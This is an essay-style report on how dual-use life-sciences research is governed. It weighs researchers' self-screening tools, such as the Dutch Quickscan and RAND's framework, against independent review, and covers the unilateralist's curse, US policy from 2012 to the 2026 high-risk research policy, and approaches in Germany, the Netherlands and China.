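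This is the reason to build a culture of responsibility as well as a set of rules. *Responsibilities or Requirements* contrasts two ways of raising biosecurity with scientists. Security officials and diplomats tend to begin with what the law requires of scientists, while others begin with what scientists should do as members of a profession. The difference matters most where the law has gaps. According to Himmel, treaties, regulations, codes and funding rules cover universities and public research reasonably well but do not fully cover private companies, where a scientist's own sense of responsibility may be the only check. *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (Revill, Husbands and Bowman, 2018) reports that Sue Meek, who chaired an international workshop in Zagreb in 2018, told participants that good oversight had to go beyond "box-checking" and that scientists should ideally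 think about misuse before they start a project.

Researchers are therefore in a good position to screen their own work for misuse, though this does not establish that they do so or that they fairly judge any risks they find.

### Duties of care and their limits

Supporters of self-screening also need a moral argument, because being able to notice a danger does not by itself create a duty to look for it. Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, treated the dual-use dilemma as a moral problem for researchers as well as governments. They presumed that biological research was permissible unless there was a special reason against it, such as a high probability of great loss of life. In a book of the same title, Miller and Selgelid (2008) added that scientists should know how others could misuse their work, and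 should sometimes avoid a project when the potential for harm is great.

They also advised looking for a way round the dilemma before accepting a trade-off. For a scientist, that means asking whether a different experiment could answer the same question without producing the dangerous result.

Ehni (2008), in *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, addressed the view that only the attacker is to blame for an attack. Ehni imagined a scientist who publishes basic research with a detailed description of a harmful application, followed some months later by an attack that obviously draws on the article. The scientist did not plan or encourage the attack, but the article gave the attacker something necessary. Ehni compared this to telling people where to find stones and mentioning that a stone can go through a window. The remark is usually harmless, but if people nearby are looking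 for stones to throw and the speaker should have known it, the speaker is negligent and bears a small share of the responsibility. Scientists can't avoid that share by refusing to look, because it depends on what they should have known.

Ehni proposed four duties for scientists: to stop some lines of research, to look systematically for harmful applications, to warn the authorities about them, and sometimes to keep results secret. Like the duty to help others, these are what Kant called imperfect duties, which bind people but leave them to judge when and how to act. The duties can also conflict, because looking systematically for harmful applications might mean doing experiments that the duty to stop would rule out.

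Ehni accepted that it could be very hard to work out what the duties require in a particular case, and thought the burden was far too great for a single scientist or editor. Scientists would need colleagues who were familiar with the problem and information about threats that only public authorities could provide. Ehni therefore wanted a joint body of scientists and officials to take on most of the burden. Ehni thus supported self-screening only partly, treating the individual's awareness as indispensable but insufficient.

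In *Taking due care* (2008), the ethicist Frida Kuhlau and colleagues examined six proposed obligations for life scientists and asked which were reasonable. They rejected the obligations to prevent bioterrorism and to help respond to it, because both lie beyond life scientists' responsibility. They found it more reasonable to expect scientists to consider the possible harmful implications of their own research, to protect access to sensitive materials, technology and knowledge, and to report activities that worry them.

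A scientist who takes due care checks the project, controls access to samples and sensitive files, and speaks up about a colleague who seems to be doing something dangerous, but does not have to become an intelligence analyst. Kuhlau's doctoral thesis, *Responsible Conduct in Dual Use Research*, also argued that scientists should sometimes restrict the spread of their findings, and suggested conditions that would justify this. In Uppsala University's *Scientists have a responsibility for research that can be used to harm* (2013), Kuhlau said that taking responsibility could sometimes mean "taking a hard look at your research", and even limiting what one publishes and where.

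The duties in *Taking due care* apply only to harm that is foreseeable and highly probable. This protects scientists from blame for remote possibilities, but the threshold may be too high. Any one paper is nearly always unlikely to lead to an attack, and people worry about some papers because the harm would be enormous if one did. A duty that begins only when harm is highly probable would hardly ever apply to the cases people argue about.

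### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Miller and Selgelid offered a crude measure of danger, calculated by multiplying the probability of a bad outcome by how bad it would be, for example in lives lost. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths then counts the same as one certain death. But they doubted that anyone could estimate such probabilities reliably in biology, partly because attackers and defenders react to each other. If the probability is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the result is too.

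The precautionary principle applies when people have reason to fear serious harm but cannot reliably quantify it. Kuhlau, Höglund and colleagues (2011), in *A Precautionary Principle for Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences*, adapted it to this debate, arguing that a serious and credible concern about a threat to health and security is enough to oblige the scientific community to take precautions. The German Ethics Council also concluded that precaution should be the main principle governing scientists' responsibility for dual-use research of concern. *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* explains that this puts the burden on scientists to show that the research should go ahead and that they are doing it responsibly.

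The precautionary principle sets a lower threshold for action by an individual scientist than the 2008 account of due care, under which the duty begins when harm is likely. Under the principle, a credible worry is enough to require some action, and the scientist needs a reason to carry on as before.

Lev and Keren (2025), in *Addressing the risks of dual use research*, object that the principle gives scientists little guidance about what to do. Abandoning a study of a dangerous virus seems cautious if the worry is terrorism, but reckless if the worry is the next natural epidemic. Lev and Keren do not think scientists can solve this by weighing the risks and benefits on their own, since their biases and limited knowledge make mistakes likely. They want scientists to share the job with others who can analyze the risks and benefits more fully and with less bias.

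More specific questions help to some extent. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the NIH, Selgelid (2016) proposed eight considerations that can each make a study more or less acceptable, rather than a single line between acceptable and unacceptable work. Selgelid meant them mainly for funding decisions, but researchers can use several of them to assess their own plans, by asking how important the question is, whether the experiment is likely to answer it, and whether less risky research would do as much good.

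In some cases, caution gives a clear answer. Miller and Selgelid discussed Susan Wright's argument that nobody can justify creating a dangerous organism for defensive purposes without evidence that an enemy might use one like it. They thought this left hard questions about what counts as evidence, but they agreed that it is unnecessary and too risky to make a microbe that exists only in a scientist's imagination.

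Precaution seems most useful in helping a scientist decide when to pause and ask somebody else. It is much less useful for deciding what to do after that.

### What a self-screen consists of

The Netherlands Biosecurity Office built a free online questionnaire, the Dual-Use Quickscan, for people who work with microorganisms. In *Dual-Use Quickscan*, Vennis, Schaap and colleagues (2021) explain that the developers drew the questions from existing guidance and then asked researchers, safety officers and other specialists to review them. A researcher answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" to 15 questions about the organism's characteristics, the knowledge and technology involved, and the consequences for the environment, the economy and society if somebody misused the work. Each question comes with an explanation and published examples. The questionnaire also covers animal and plant diseases and organisms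 that regulators class as less dangerous.

The more "yes" answers a project gets on the Quickscan, the more likely it is to have dual-use features, but a "yes" does not mean that the project has to stop. An "unknown" means that the answer may become clear later. In both cases the researcher should talk to a biorisk management adviser, who may be the institution's biological safety officer. Consulting the adviser about an "unknown" as well as a "yes" is a modest form of precaution. Even if every answer is "no", Vennis and colleagues say only that a problem is unlikely.

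Researchers in Britain have faced a much shorter check. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* (Bezuidenhout and Morrison, 2016) reports that the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, asked grant applicants to confirm that they had considered whether their research "could generate outcomes that could be misused for harmful purposes". Wellcome and two public funders, the Medical Research Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, also stressed that researchers should identify, consider and report cases of concern. Asking for confirmation raises the subject with every applicant, but an applicant can truthfully confirm after a few seconds' thought, and the answer gives a reviewer nothing to examine.

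After a check, the simplest option is to proceed, and most projects should. If one part of the plan is worrying, researchers can change the design. If they can't tell how serious the danger is, they can seek advice. They can delay an experiment or a paper while a committee reviews it or others prepare a defence. They can withhold details when the main finding is useful but some of the methods or data are risky. They can also stop, which makes sense when the danger is serious and none of the milder options would reduce it enough.

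RAND, an American research organisation, has written a more formal version for policy and technical research at its Meselson Center. Under the *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), the lead researcher scores the probability and the impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores together place the project in one of four risk groups. Low-risk work proceeds without restriction. Riskier work may continue with limits on publishing methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation may halt a project. Managers and an independent reviewing body also weigh the benefits, so the scores alone do not determine the outcome.

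The timing of the checks matters as much as the questions. EVA GLOBAL (2024), a network of virus collections, acknowledges that dual use often comes up only at publication. Vennis and colleagues recommend filling in the Quickscan for a new project, after an important change or any unforeseen result, and before publishing. RAND's researchers answer one set of questions before they submit a proposal and another within eight weeks of starting, or by the project's midpoint if that comes sooner. They answer both sets again at the end so that reviewers can compare the answers.

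That comparison is possible only if somebody keeps a record. On an NIH self-assessment form, a researcher who answers "yes" to any question has to supply further information. The researcher then states whether anyone could readily use the results to harm the public, and signs and dates the form. A safety official or committee also signs it. A record like this lets the researcher show later what he or she knew and did. According to *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, Gigi Gronvall thinks that scientists with particularly worrying studies should be able to explain why the work is important and how they have reduced the risk. The record can itself be sensitive, since it may describe exactly what an attacker would like to know. For security reasons, the Quickscan keeps the answers on the researcher's own computer, where the researcher can save them as a PDF.

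### An invented case

Suppose a university team wants to improve a vaccine for a farm animal disease because it does not protect every animal. The lead scientist fills in a questionnaire while writing the grant application, answering "no" to nearly every question but "unknown" when asked whether the project could show someone how to defeat the vaccine.

The scientist takes the form to the university's safety adviser. They agree that most of the project is harmless, but that one planned set of experiments would look for ways to make the vaccine fail. The team replaces those experiments with a study of animals that have already fallen ill on farms despite vaccination. This will take longer and may give a less complete answer, but it still addresses the farmers' problem. The scientist files the form with a note of the change and the reason for it.

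A year later, a doctoral student notices that the vaccine has a weakness that could affect far more animals than expected. The student tells the lead scientist, and they go through the questionnaire again, changing the "unknown" to a "yes". The obvious next experiment would show how serious the weakness could become. They postpone it, restrict access to the data and go back to the adviser, who calls in the university's committee and a security specialist. The committee concludes that the experiment would do little to improve the vaccine and might help someone attack a country's livestock. The team drops it, continues the rest of the project and warns the vaccine's manufacturer and the veterinary authorities.

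The team makes its last check when it has a draft paper. Vets need to know that the vaccine can fail, but they do not need every result that explains why. The researchers wait a few months so that the manufacturer can respond. They then submit the paper without one set of data and tell the editor what they left out and why. The editor may disagree or ask to show the missing data to reviewers in confidence. The team adds the decision and the editor's reply to its file.

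The team has now used most of the available options, and it has still finished the project and published the main finding. But this depended on the student recognising the problem and feeling able to mention it, and on the lead scientist being willing to give up an interesting experiment. If the scientist had dismissed the concern, the adviser might never have heard about the result.

### Decisions about AI models

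Developers of AI models for biology face a similar choice when they decide what data to use. In 2025, the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its collaborators released Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. Citing the risk of misuse, they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes people, other animals and plants.

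Another team thought about misuse much later. Its members had spent decades using computers to help design drugs before they found their models could also propose compounds with potential as chemical weapons. "The thought had never struck us," they wrote, in a passage that Flores-Coronado and colleagues quote. They had been vaguely aware of security concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals, but assumed these did not apply to people who worked mainly on computers. They then restricted access to details of the model.

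This team knew its own work extremely well, yet nobody on it asked whether the work could be misused. The case therefore counts against relying on researchers to think of misuse unprompted. It is also a fairly good argument for a questionnaire, because the team acted sensibly as soon as the subject came up.

### Time, training and security knowledge

Many scientists would say they are the wrong people to screen their work for misuse. They have grants to write and students to supervise, and most have never studied weapons or terrorism. Himmel found that life scientists generally learn about biosafety in their training, but that many are less familiar with biosecurity and may not have access to guidance on it. Bezuidenhout and Morrison described ethics training for scientists as patchy, and doubted it was reasonable to expect scientists to carry these responsibilities without much more of it.

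They also pointed out that funders make conflicting demands. Funders that ask researchers to think about misuse may also require them, in the same application process, to share their data with as few restrictions as possible. Individual researchers then have to decide which demand takes priority.

The usual reply is that a first check only has to show the researcher when to get advice. In their account of the dilemma, Miller and Selgelid separated three questions that people often treat as one, which helps to show why this could work. Biologists are best able to say whether an experiment could produce something dangerous. Security experts are better placed to judge whether anyone is likely to turn it into a weapon, and public health experts can best estimate how many people would fall ill. A researcher filling in the Quickscan mainly has to answer the biological question, and can start on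 the others without having to settle them.

A light check also limits the burden on researchers. On RAND's form, a researcher who expects to produce no hazardous information answers "no" to the opening question and can skip the rest of that part. The Quickscan has 15 questions, and only some of the people who complete it will need to meet an adviser. These checks are close to the quick one that Douglas thought scientists should do even under good regulators, and far lighter than the written attestation that US policy now requires for some projects.

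The reply is persuasive about the burden of time but less so about knowledge, because a researcher has to recognise that a question applies before answering "yes" or "unknown". A mistaken "no" could prevent any further review, as Harris feared it would under the NSABB's 2007 proposal. The Dutch procedure reduces this danger by having researchers share their results with the adviser, who can ask for more information. But an institution has to make that sharing routine, because the Quickscan doesn't send the answers to anyone.

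Researchers also have to feel safe answering honestly whether their work could be misused. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation of recklessness, which leads to silence instead of reflection. A scientist who expects a "yes" to bring suspicion and months of delay has a strong reason to conclude that the answer is "no". Institutions can weaken that reason by treating a "yes" as an ordinary request for help and answering it quickly.

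Researchers who screen their own work also need someone who can answer their questions. In the 2021 Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their preparedness for outbreaks, Mexico and Argentina received zero out of 100 for oversight of dual-use research and a culture of responsible science. The United States and Canada received 50. Flores-Coronado and colleagues, who report the scores, note that critics think the index favours rich countries because it relies on published documents. Even so, a researcher at a small company or a poorly funded university may fill in a questionnaire carefully, mark some answers "unknown", and have no trained adviser to ask about them.

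## The case for giving the decision to someone else

Supporters of independent oversight agree that researchers are usually the first to notice a danger in their own work, but they object to researchers deciding what to do about it. Researchers gain from going ahead, they know little about who might want to misuse a result, and a mistake would mostly hurt people who had no say in the decision.

### What researchers stand to gain

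Scientists who decide that a result is too dangerous to publish may lose the paper, the credit for the discovery and perhaps the next grant. If they decide it is safe, they lose nothing unless somebody misuses it, which might happen years later in a way that nobody can trace to the paper. This difference can influence even an honest scientist, because in a close case people tend to be more easily convinced by arguments for what they already want to do.

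Asking colleagues to decide reduces the conflict of interest without removing it. The members of a university committee are not named on the paper, but they work for the institution that receives the grant, and they may hope for similar treatment when their own projects are reviewed. Salloch (2018), in *The dual use of research ethics committees*, warns that a scientific community that regulates itself is biased towards avoiding restrictions, because its members are under constant pressure to produce and publish new results.

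A researcher's conflict of interest is a good reason to give someone else the final decision, but outside reviewers have interests too. An official who approves an experiment that later causes an outbreak will face an inquiry, whereas nobody will blame the official for deaths that a rejected vaccine study might have prevented. An outside reviewer may therefore be too cautious for much the same reason that a researcher may be too bold.

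### How far a profession can police itself

Salloch, a German medical ethicist, asked whether the research ethics committees that already vet medical studies could also screen research for misuse. Sociologists often identify professions by features such as an ethical code and the right to regulate themselves. Society grants that right because members have expert knowledge that others lack. Salloch argues that professions therefore have the right to regulate themselves only on matters their expertise covers.

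An ethics committee can understand the biology of an experiment and protect the participants. German committees usually include three members with a background in clinical medicine, one expert in medical ethics and one person qualified as a judge, but none of them has to know anything about terrorism or biological warfare. When Salloch wrote, the committees also had no established link to the security agencies.

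Salloch also argues that professional ethics mainly governs the profession's own members, whereas the people who might misuse research are mostly outsiders. This argument is less persuasive, because scientists can adopt rules that make misuse harder for outsiders, just as a bank's rules for its staff are largely meant to stop outside thieves. The FBI's suspect in the anthrax case was also a member of the profession.

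Salloch would keep self-governance but add legal regulation in the riskiest fields. Scientists would still teach biosecurity, train their staff and run committees to advise colleagues who see a possible misuse of their own work.

The usual objection to legal regulation is that it threatens scientific freedom. Salloch relies here on the philosopher Nicholas Evans, who examined the argument in *Great Expectations* (2013), after the H5N1 dispute. People who value scientific freedom for its own sake still have to weigh it against preventing mass casualties, which Evans argued can outweigh it. Others value freedom because it produces reliable science. But scientists can often confirm a result without full access to the dangerous parts of the research, so some restriction is compatible with reliable science. Philip Campbell would dispute that conclusion. He told the National Academies that removing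 data or methods prevents peer review and later research, though he and Evans could each be right about different papers.

### Information that scientists cannot see

Whether a finding is dangerous depends partly on who could use it. In *A Tale of Two Studies* (2007), Selgelid gave the example of the mousepox paper, which raised fears that someone could apply its finding to smallpox. That danger existed only if the person could get hold of smallpox. Much of what governments know about who might have secret stocks of the virus is classified, so neither the Australian researchers nor the journal's editors could check. The researchers consulted two leading authorities on smallpox, which was probably the best a civilian laboratory could do.

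Selgelid also did not trust governments alone to balance security against the benefits of science. He and Miller had considered arrangements ranging from complete freedom for the individual scientist to full government control, and rejected both extremes.

Secret information also makes a reviewer harder to correct. If a panel refuses a project because of an intelligence report, it may be unable to tell the researcher why, so the researcher can't point out a mistake. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that the country had an active biological weapons programme. Access to intelligence is still an advantage for an outside body, but the body needs members willing to question what the agencies tell them.

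### People who had no say

Before people join a medical trial, researchers have to explain the risks and ask for their consent. An experiment that could start an epidemic exposes far more people to risk without their consent. In most countries no ethics committee would review it, because it has no human participants.

Evans, Marc Lipsitch and Meira Levinson discussed this gap in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research* (2015). They were writing about laboratory accidents, but the people at risk from deliberate misuse have no say either. They wanted to apply principles from the Nuremberg Code to research that threatens public health, even if it involves no human subjects. Judges set out the code in 1947 after the trial of Nazi doctors. Under it, an experiment should promise benefits to society that no other method could provide, and its risks should be proportionate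 to the importance of the problem. A scientist might honestly believe that an experiment meets both conditions, but the code was written because society could not leave that judgement to the experimenter.

Selgelid's 2016 analysis added a concern about fairness. Research is more acceptable when the people who bear the risk also share in the benefits. If a laboratory in a rich country works on a dangerous flu virus, people in poor countries share the risk of a pandemic but may be the last to receive any resulting vaccine.

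The consent argument can't require everyone's permission. Asking the whole world is impossible, and the same standard would forbid driving, since every driver puts strangers at some risk. People accept that risk partly because a legislature they can vote out sets the speed limits and decides who may drive. For research, the most that consent can amount to is similar control by a public body that answers to elected officials.

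This is still a good argument against leaving the decision to the laboratory. But a national body answers only to its own citizens, while an epidemic would cross borders. People whose lives the research might save have no say when the body refuses to allow it, so they need a member who represents their interests too.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each considers the question honestly, without consulting the others, and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one laboratory will publish, and once one does, the caution of the others makes no difference.

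If *n* groups each have an independent probability *p* of mistakenly releasing research, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is 10%, that chance is 41% with five groups and 88% with twenty.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people each estimate the value of an action that any of them could take alone, and each acts if their estimate is positive. Every estimate contains some error, and the person most likely to act is the one with the most favourable estimate, who has often overestimated the most. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overvalued the item. Even if all ten laboratories have good intentions and sound judgement, the result will still depend on the most optimistic one.

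In 1939, Leo Szilard asked fellow physicists to withhold results that might lead to an atomic bomb. Several in the United States were willing to delay publication, but Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris went ahead, and the Americans then published too. Physicists did not widely withhold fission results until later.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argued that people in this position should give weight to what the others think. They can pool their evidence before anyone acts, individually adjust for the likelihood that the person most eager to act is mistaken, or agree to follow a group decision. If the ten laboratories voted, and published only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65% to about 1 in 7,000.

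The calculation has several limits:

- The 10% is invented, and nobody has measured how often scientists make this mistake. At 1%, the chance that at least one of ten laboratories publishes is just under 10%.
- Scientists' mistakes are not independent, because they have similar training and read the same journals. If all ten had exactly the same blind spot, the chance of a release would be 10%, and a vote would not reduce it.
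- Few dangerous results are in ten laboratories at once. Two teams had the H5N1 results, and with two groups the figure is 19%.
- The example assumes that publication would be harmful. When publishing would do more good than harm, having several independent laboratories is useful, because one overcautious group can't keep a valuable result from everyone.

The curse also works in reverse when several people each have a veto. If a worthwhile project needs approval from four reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the project has about a 34% chance of being stopped. A government that responds to the curse by adding reviewers can therefore end up blocking worthwhile projects.

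The calculation supports making decisions jointly. Scientists could do this without a government, as the flu researchers did when they agreed to pause their work in 2012. But a voluntary agreement works only if the most optimistic laboratory keeps to it. An outside body with the power to refuse permission can bind that laboratory, though only within its own country. If ten countries each have a separate body, the same problem arises between countries.

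### American rules from 2012 to 2025

The US government issued its first DURC policy in March 2012, during the dispute over the H5N1 papers. It required federal agencies to review the research they were already funding for projects that combined a listed agent with a listed type of experiment. This made the funder responsible for finding dual-use research, but universities still had no formal role.

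Under the 2014 policy, researchers who worked with a listed agent had to refer the project to a review entity at their institution. The institution then decided whether the work was dual use research of concern, and if so drew up a plan with the funder to reduce the risk. This was closer to the Fink committee's procedure than to the NSABB's 2007 proposal, because an investigator who saw no problem could no longer end the inquiry alone.

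In 2017 the White House added guidance on research expected to create or use especially dangerous pathogens that could cause a pandemic. A department-level panel would review such projects before an agency funded them. The Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework based on this guidance later that year and ended a funding pause that had begun in 2014.

By then a researcher could face two sets of rules for the same project. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH’s Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, explain that the 2024 policy combined them and divided regulated research into two categories, DURC and research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The policy also barred federal funding for either category in several countries, including China, Russia and Iran.

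NIH planned to apply the combined policy from May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which paused federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy. According to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, officials had 120 days to write it, until early September 2025. They finished more than ten months late, while affected projects remained suspended.

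### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The White House science office approved the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research on July 20, 2026, and the government released it on July 28. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024.

Under the U.S. Government policy, a project counts as dangerous if it meets two conditions. First, it must involve one of seven outcomes: making a biological agent more harmful, weakening immunity or vaccines against it, helping it resist treatment or avoid detection, making it hardier or easier to spread, changing what it can infect, making a population more susceptible to it, or bringing back an eradicated or extinct agent. Second, it must be capable of seriously harming society, for example by damaging public health, farming, the economy or national security, or by creating an information hazard.

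Research is DGOF research if it meets the condition about harm and seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the outcomes. Agencies may not fund it. Research that could lead to one of the outcomes is "potential DGOF", and an agency may fund it after an independent review.

That review is meant to ensure that the project stays outside the prohibited category, so the researcher's plan for reducing risk must include any changes to the experiments that this requires. Under the 2017 guidance, a department could decide that a very risky experiment was worth doing and fund it with safeguards. The new policy removes that option for anything classed as DGOF research. At an earlier point, reviewers are still supposed to weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and treatments against its possible harm to society.

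Purely computational research is mostly exempt from the prohibition, even if it designs new forms of biological agents. But the policy does apply if a proposal includes plans to make such a design in the laboratory and the result could be dangerous. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group of agencies to watch developments where AI and biology meet.

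### What researchers and institutions must do

Before applying for federal money, the principal investigator must determine whether the proposed research is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research or potential DGOF research, and confirm the answer in writing. If it may be either, the investigator and the institution's review entity must prepare an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the investigator and review entity must also complete a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk.

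Investigators must keep evaluating their work after it starts. If a project that has not been through independent review begins to look like potential DGOF research, the investigator should halt it, prepare an initial analysis with the review entity and inform the funder. If it may have become DGOF research, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the funder, the review entity and the institution's designated contact within 24 hours.

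The institutional review entity needs at least five members who know enough biology to review such research and have no conflict of interest in the projects they review. Institutions are encouraged, but not required, to include local residents. The entity checks at least once a year that approved projects are following their plans, and it keeps records of compliance. The designated contact certifies that every federal application is accurate and truthful. Institutions must also train researchers every year.

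An institution that receives federal money for life sciences research must evaluate all its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report any privately funded DGOF or potential DGOF work to its main federal funder each year.

### The independent body and the penalties

Federal agencies must set up a single independent review body for the whole government. Its members will be officials and specialists in fields from microbiology and medicine to ethics, law enforcement and national security. The government must disclose their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies can share information with the body, which partly answers the complaint that scientists cannot see the threat. The body should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 if the case is expedited, and must report publicly each year on its recommendations.

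The body is independent of the researcher but not of the government. Federal agencies create it, and officials sit on it. It only makes a recommendation, and the agency that wants to fund the research decides. A critic who worries that scientists have a stake in their own projects could reasonably worry that a funding agency has one too.

The policy also deals with researchers who wrongly say that their work is harmless. Funding agencies must look for dangerous projects that investigators and institutions have missed, and the review body may audit up to 25% of all negative attestations each year. Because 25% is only a maximum, the body could comply while auditing very few. Even a random audit of the full 25% would miss three out of four wrong attestations.

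A researcher or institution that breaks the rules may lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. This penalty can follow a deliberately false attestation or a "failure to recognize and report" DGOF research that nobody had expected. The wording allows agencies to punish honest mistakes severely, though they may not do so in practice. A researcher's violation may also count against the employer. Funding agreements must treat compliance as material to payment under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law that lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false might therefore have a financial reason to report it.

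The policy only advises journals. Editors could consider reviewing manuscripts on potential DGOF research more strictly than in ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify such work in their cover letters, the authors must describe the precautions they took, any limits on information that came with the funding, and the status of the institution's review. But the policy doesn't require journals to ask, or to reject any manuscript.

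### Compulsory screening without the final say

Researchers must do more under the new policy than most supporters of self-screening asked of them. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes a "shared responsibility of every scientist" to weigh the benefits and risks of every experiment. According to the U.S. Government summary, researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each review the research and attest that it is not in a prohibited category before funding or work can proceed.

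In the previous section, the hypothetical cattle vaccine team postponed its next experiment and chose to ask for advice after the student noticed the weakness. If the team had a federal grant and the work might now be DGOF research, the policy would require the lead scientist to stop it and notify the funder within a day. The team could argue for continuing, but it would not make the decision. If it kept quiet, it could lose its funding for years.

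A researcher who answers "no" still has some influence, because most "no" answers will never get a full independent review. But the institution has to certify the application, the funder has to check it, and an auditor may look at it later. Harris objected to the NSABB's 2007 proposal mainly because it would not have required anyone else to check a "no", and the new policy largely meets that objection. Scientists have had mixed reactions, and SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some who favour tighter regulation fear the policy's wording is too vague.

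Much of this still depends on guidance that agencies have to write. The review body was due by October 18, 2026. Funding agencies had until November 17 to issue guidance for institutions on roles, responsibilities and review standards. By mid-January 2027, departments must issue more general guidance suited to their own work, and institutions must have their review entities in place.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers, states that projects already flagged as potential DGOF will stay paused until the guidance and the review body exist. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still described the agency's own requirements as forthcoming. No agency's guidance was widely known by December 5, 2026, although an agency may have issued some quietly. Researchers therefore know what the policy forbids but may not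 yet know how an agency will interpret a borderline case.

NIH is also rewriting its safety rules for genetic engineering, which local biosafety committees depend on. It released a draft in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. Since June 2025, the committees have had to post their meeting minutes on a public website, which should make it easier to spot the sort of committee Harris complained about.

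### Germany, the Netherlands and China

German institutions disagreed openly about how much control people outside science should have. In May 2014, the German Ethics Council, which advises the parliament and government, recommended a legal definition of DURC and a national commission that researchers would have to consult. Several members wanted to go further and require approval from a federal authority.

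The German Research Foundation and the National Academy of Sciences preferred self-governance. Their recommendations, also from 2014, asked research institutions to write their own rules and set up ethics committees to advise on security-relevant research. They also created a joint committee to help institutions do this. By March 2018, according to Salloch, some institutions had created new committees and others had given the task to existing ones. Some were still planning, and a few did not intend to review such research. Evidence about how the committees handled real cases was only anecdotal.

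German law already gives ethics committees binding power over drug trials, which may not start without a committee's approval. For much other medical research, a doctor only has to seek a committee's advice. German legislators have therefore been willing to let a committee stop research when patients are at risk. The scientific bodies would have to explain why a committee should have less power when the whole public is at risk.

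The Netherlands also relies mainly on advice. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences published a biosecurity code of conduct in 2007, and the Netherlands Biosecurity Office offers guidance and the Quickscan described earlier. Neither can forbid an experiment. But in 2012 the Dutch government required one of the H5N1 teams to get an export licence before sending its paper to an American journal, which allowed officials to block it. A researcher could therefore receive only advice during a project and then face a legal barrier once it was finished.

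China has written the decision into law. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, divides biotechnology research and development into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must obtain approval or register the work with the authorities, assess the risks and prepare a plan for controlling them. An organisation that does prohibited research can be fined at least one million yuan, and the people responsible can be banned from such work for ten years or for life.

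The Chinese law applies to a project regardless of who funds it, so it covers private companies that the American policy does not. But state approval gives little protection if the state itself wants to misuse the research. Attacks are also too rare to show which of these systems prevents more harm, so the systems can be compared only by who checks the work, who can refuse it and which researchers they leave out.

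### What outside reviewers miss

Defenders of self-governance say that a panel can't know a specialised field as well as the people working in it. A body that covers everything from plant diseases to cybersecurity may have nobody who studies the applicant's virus. It could invite a specialist, but in a small field the people who understand a project best are often the applicant's collaborators or rivals, whom conflict-of-interest rules may exclude. The panel then has to rely heavily on the risk assessment, which the applicant helped to write.

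The mousepox committees are only weak evidence for this objection, because they were not looking for misuse, and a committee asked to look for it might have done better. The objection is strongest on technical questions, such as whether an experiment is likely to produce a dangerous result. It is weaker on whether the public should accept the risk, because a specialist in a virus has no special authority on that question.

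Funding rules also leave gaps. The US government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all DGOF research, because the policy works by attaching conditions to federal money. A company that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The policy warns that failing to do so may affect its chances of federal funding later, but this gives little incentive to a company that never intends to apply. Universities with federal funding must report privately funded DGOF research, but the policy does not forbid it. A group of agencies is to consider ways to cover private work, including new laws.

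If the rules push risky research into private laboratories or abroad, fewer people will be able to see it. That is more a reason to extend the rules to private work, as China has done, than to drop them.

Independent reviewers can notice a danger in a proposal that the applicant missed or played down, but they still depend on someone in the laboratory to recognise and report an unexpected result.

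## Can researchers recognise misuse potential in their own work?

Self-screening depends on researchers noticing when their work could help someone cause harm, and outside reviewers rely on them to report unexpected results. There is no agreed standard for testing how well researchers tell dangerous projects from safe ones, because specialists disagree about which projects are dangerous. Studies therefore cover easier questions, such as whether scientists think about misuse, whether they have changed their work because of concerns about it, and whether reviewers agree about the same project.

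### What American scientists reported in 2009

The National Academies and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) sent an online questionnaire to 10,000 of the AAAS's life scientists. Only 1,570 (15.7%) completed it, though others answered some of the questions. According to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey* (2009), 260 of the 1,744 people who answered the relevant question (about 15%) said they had changed their work because they worried that someone might misuse it for bioterrorism.

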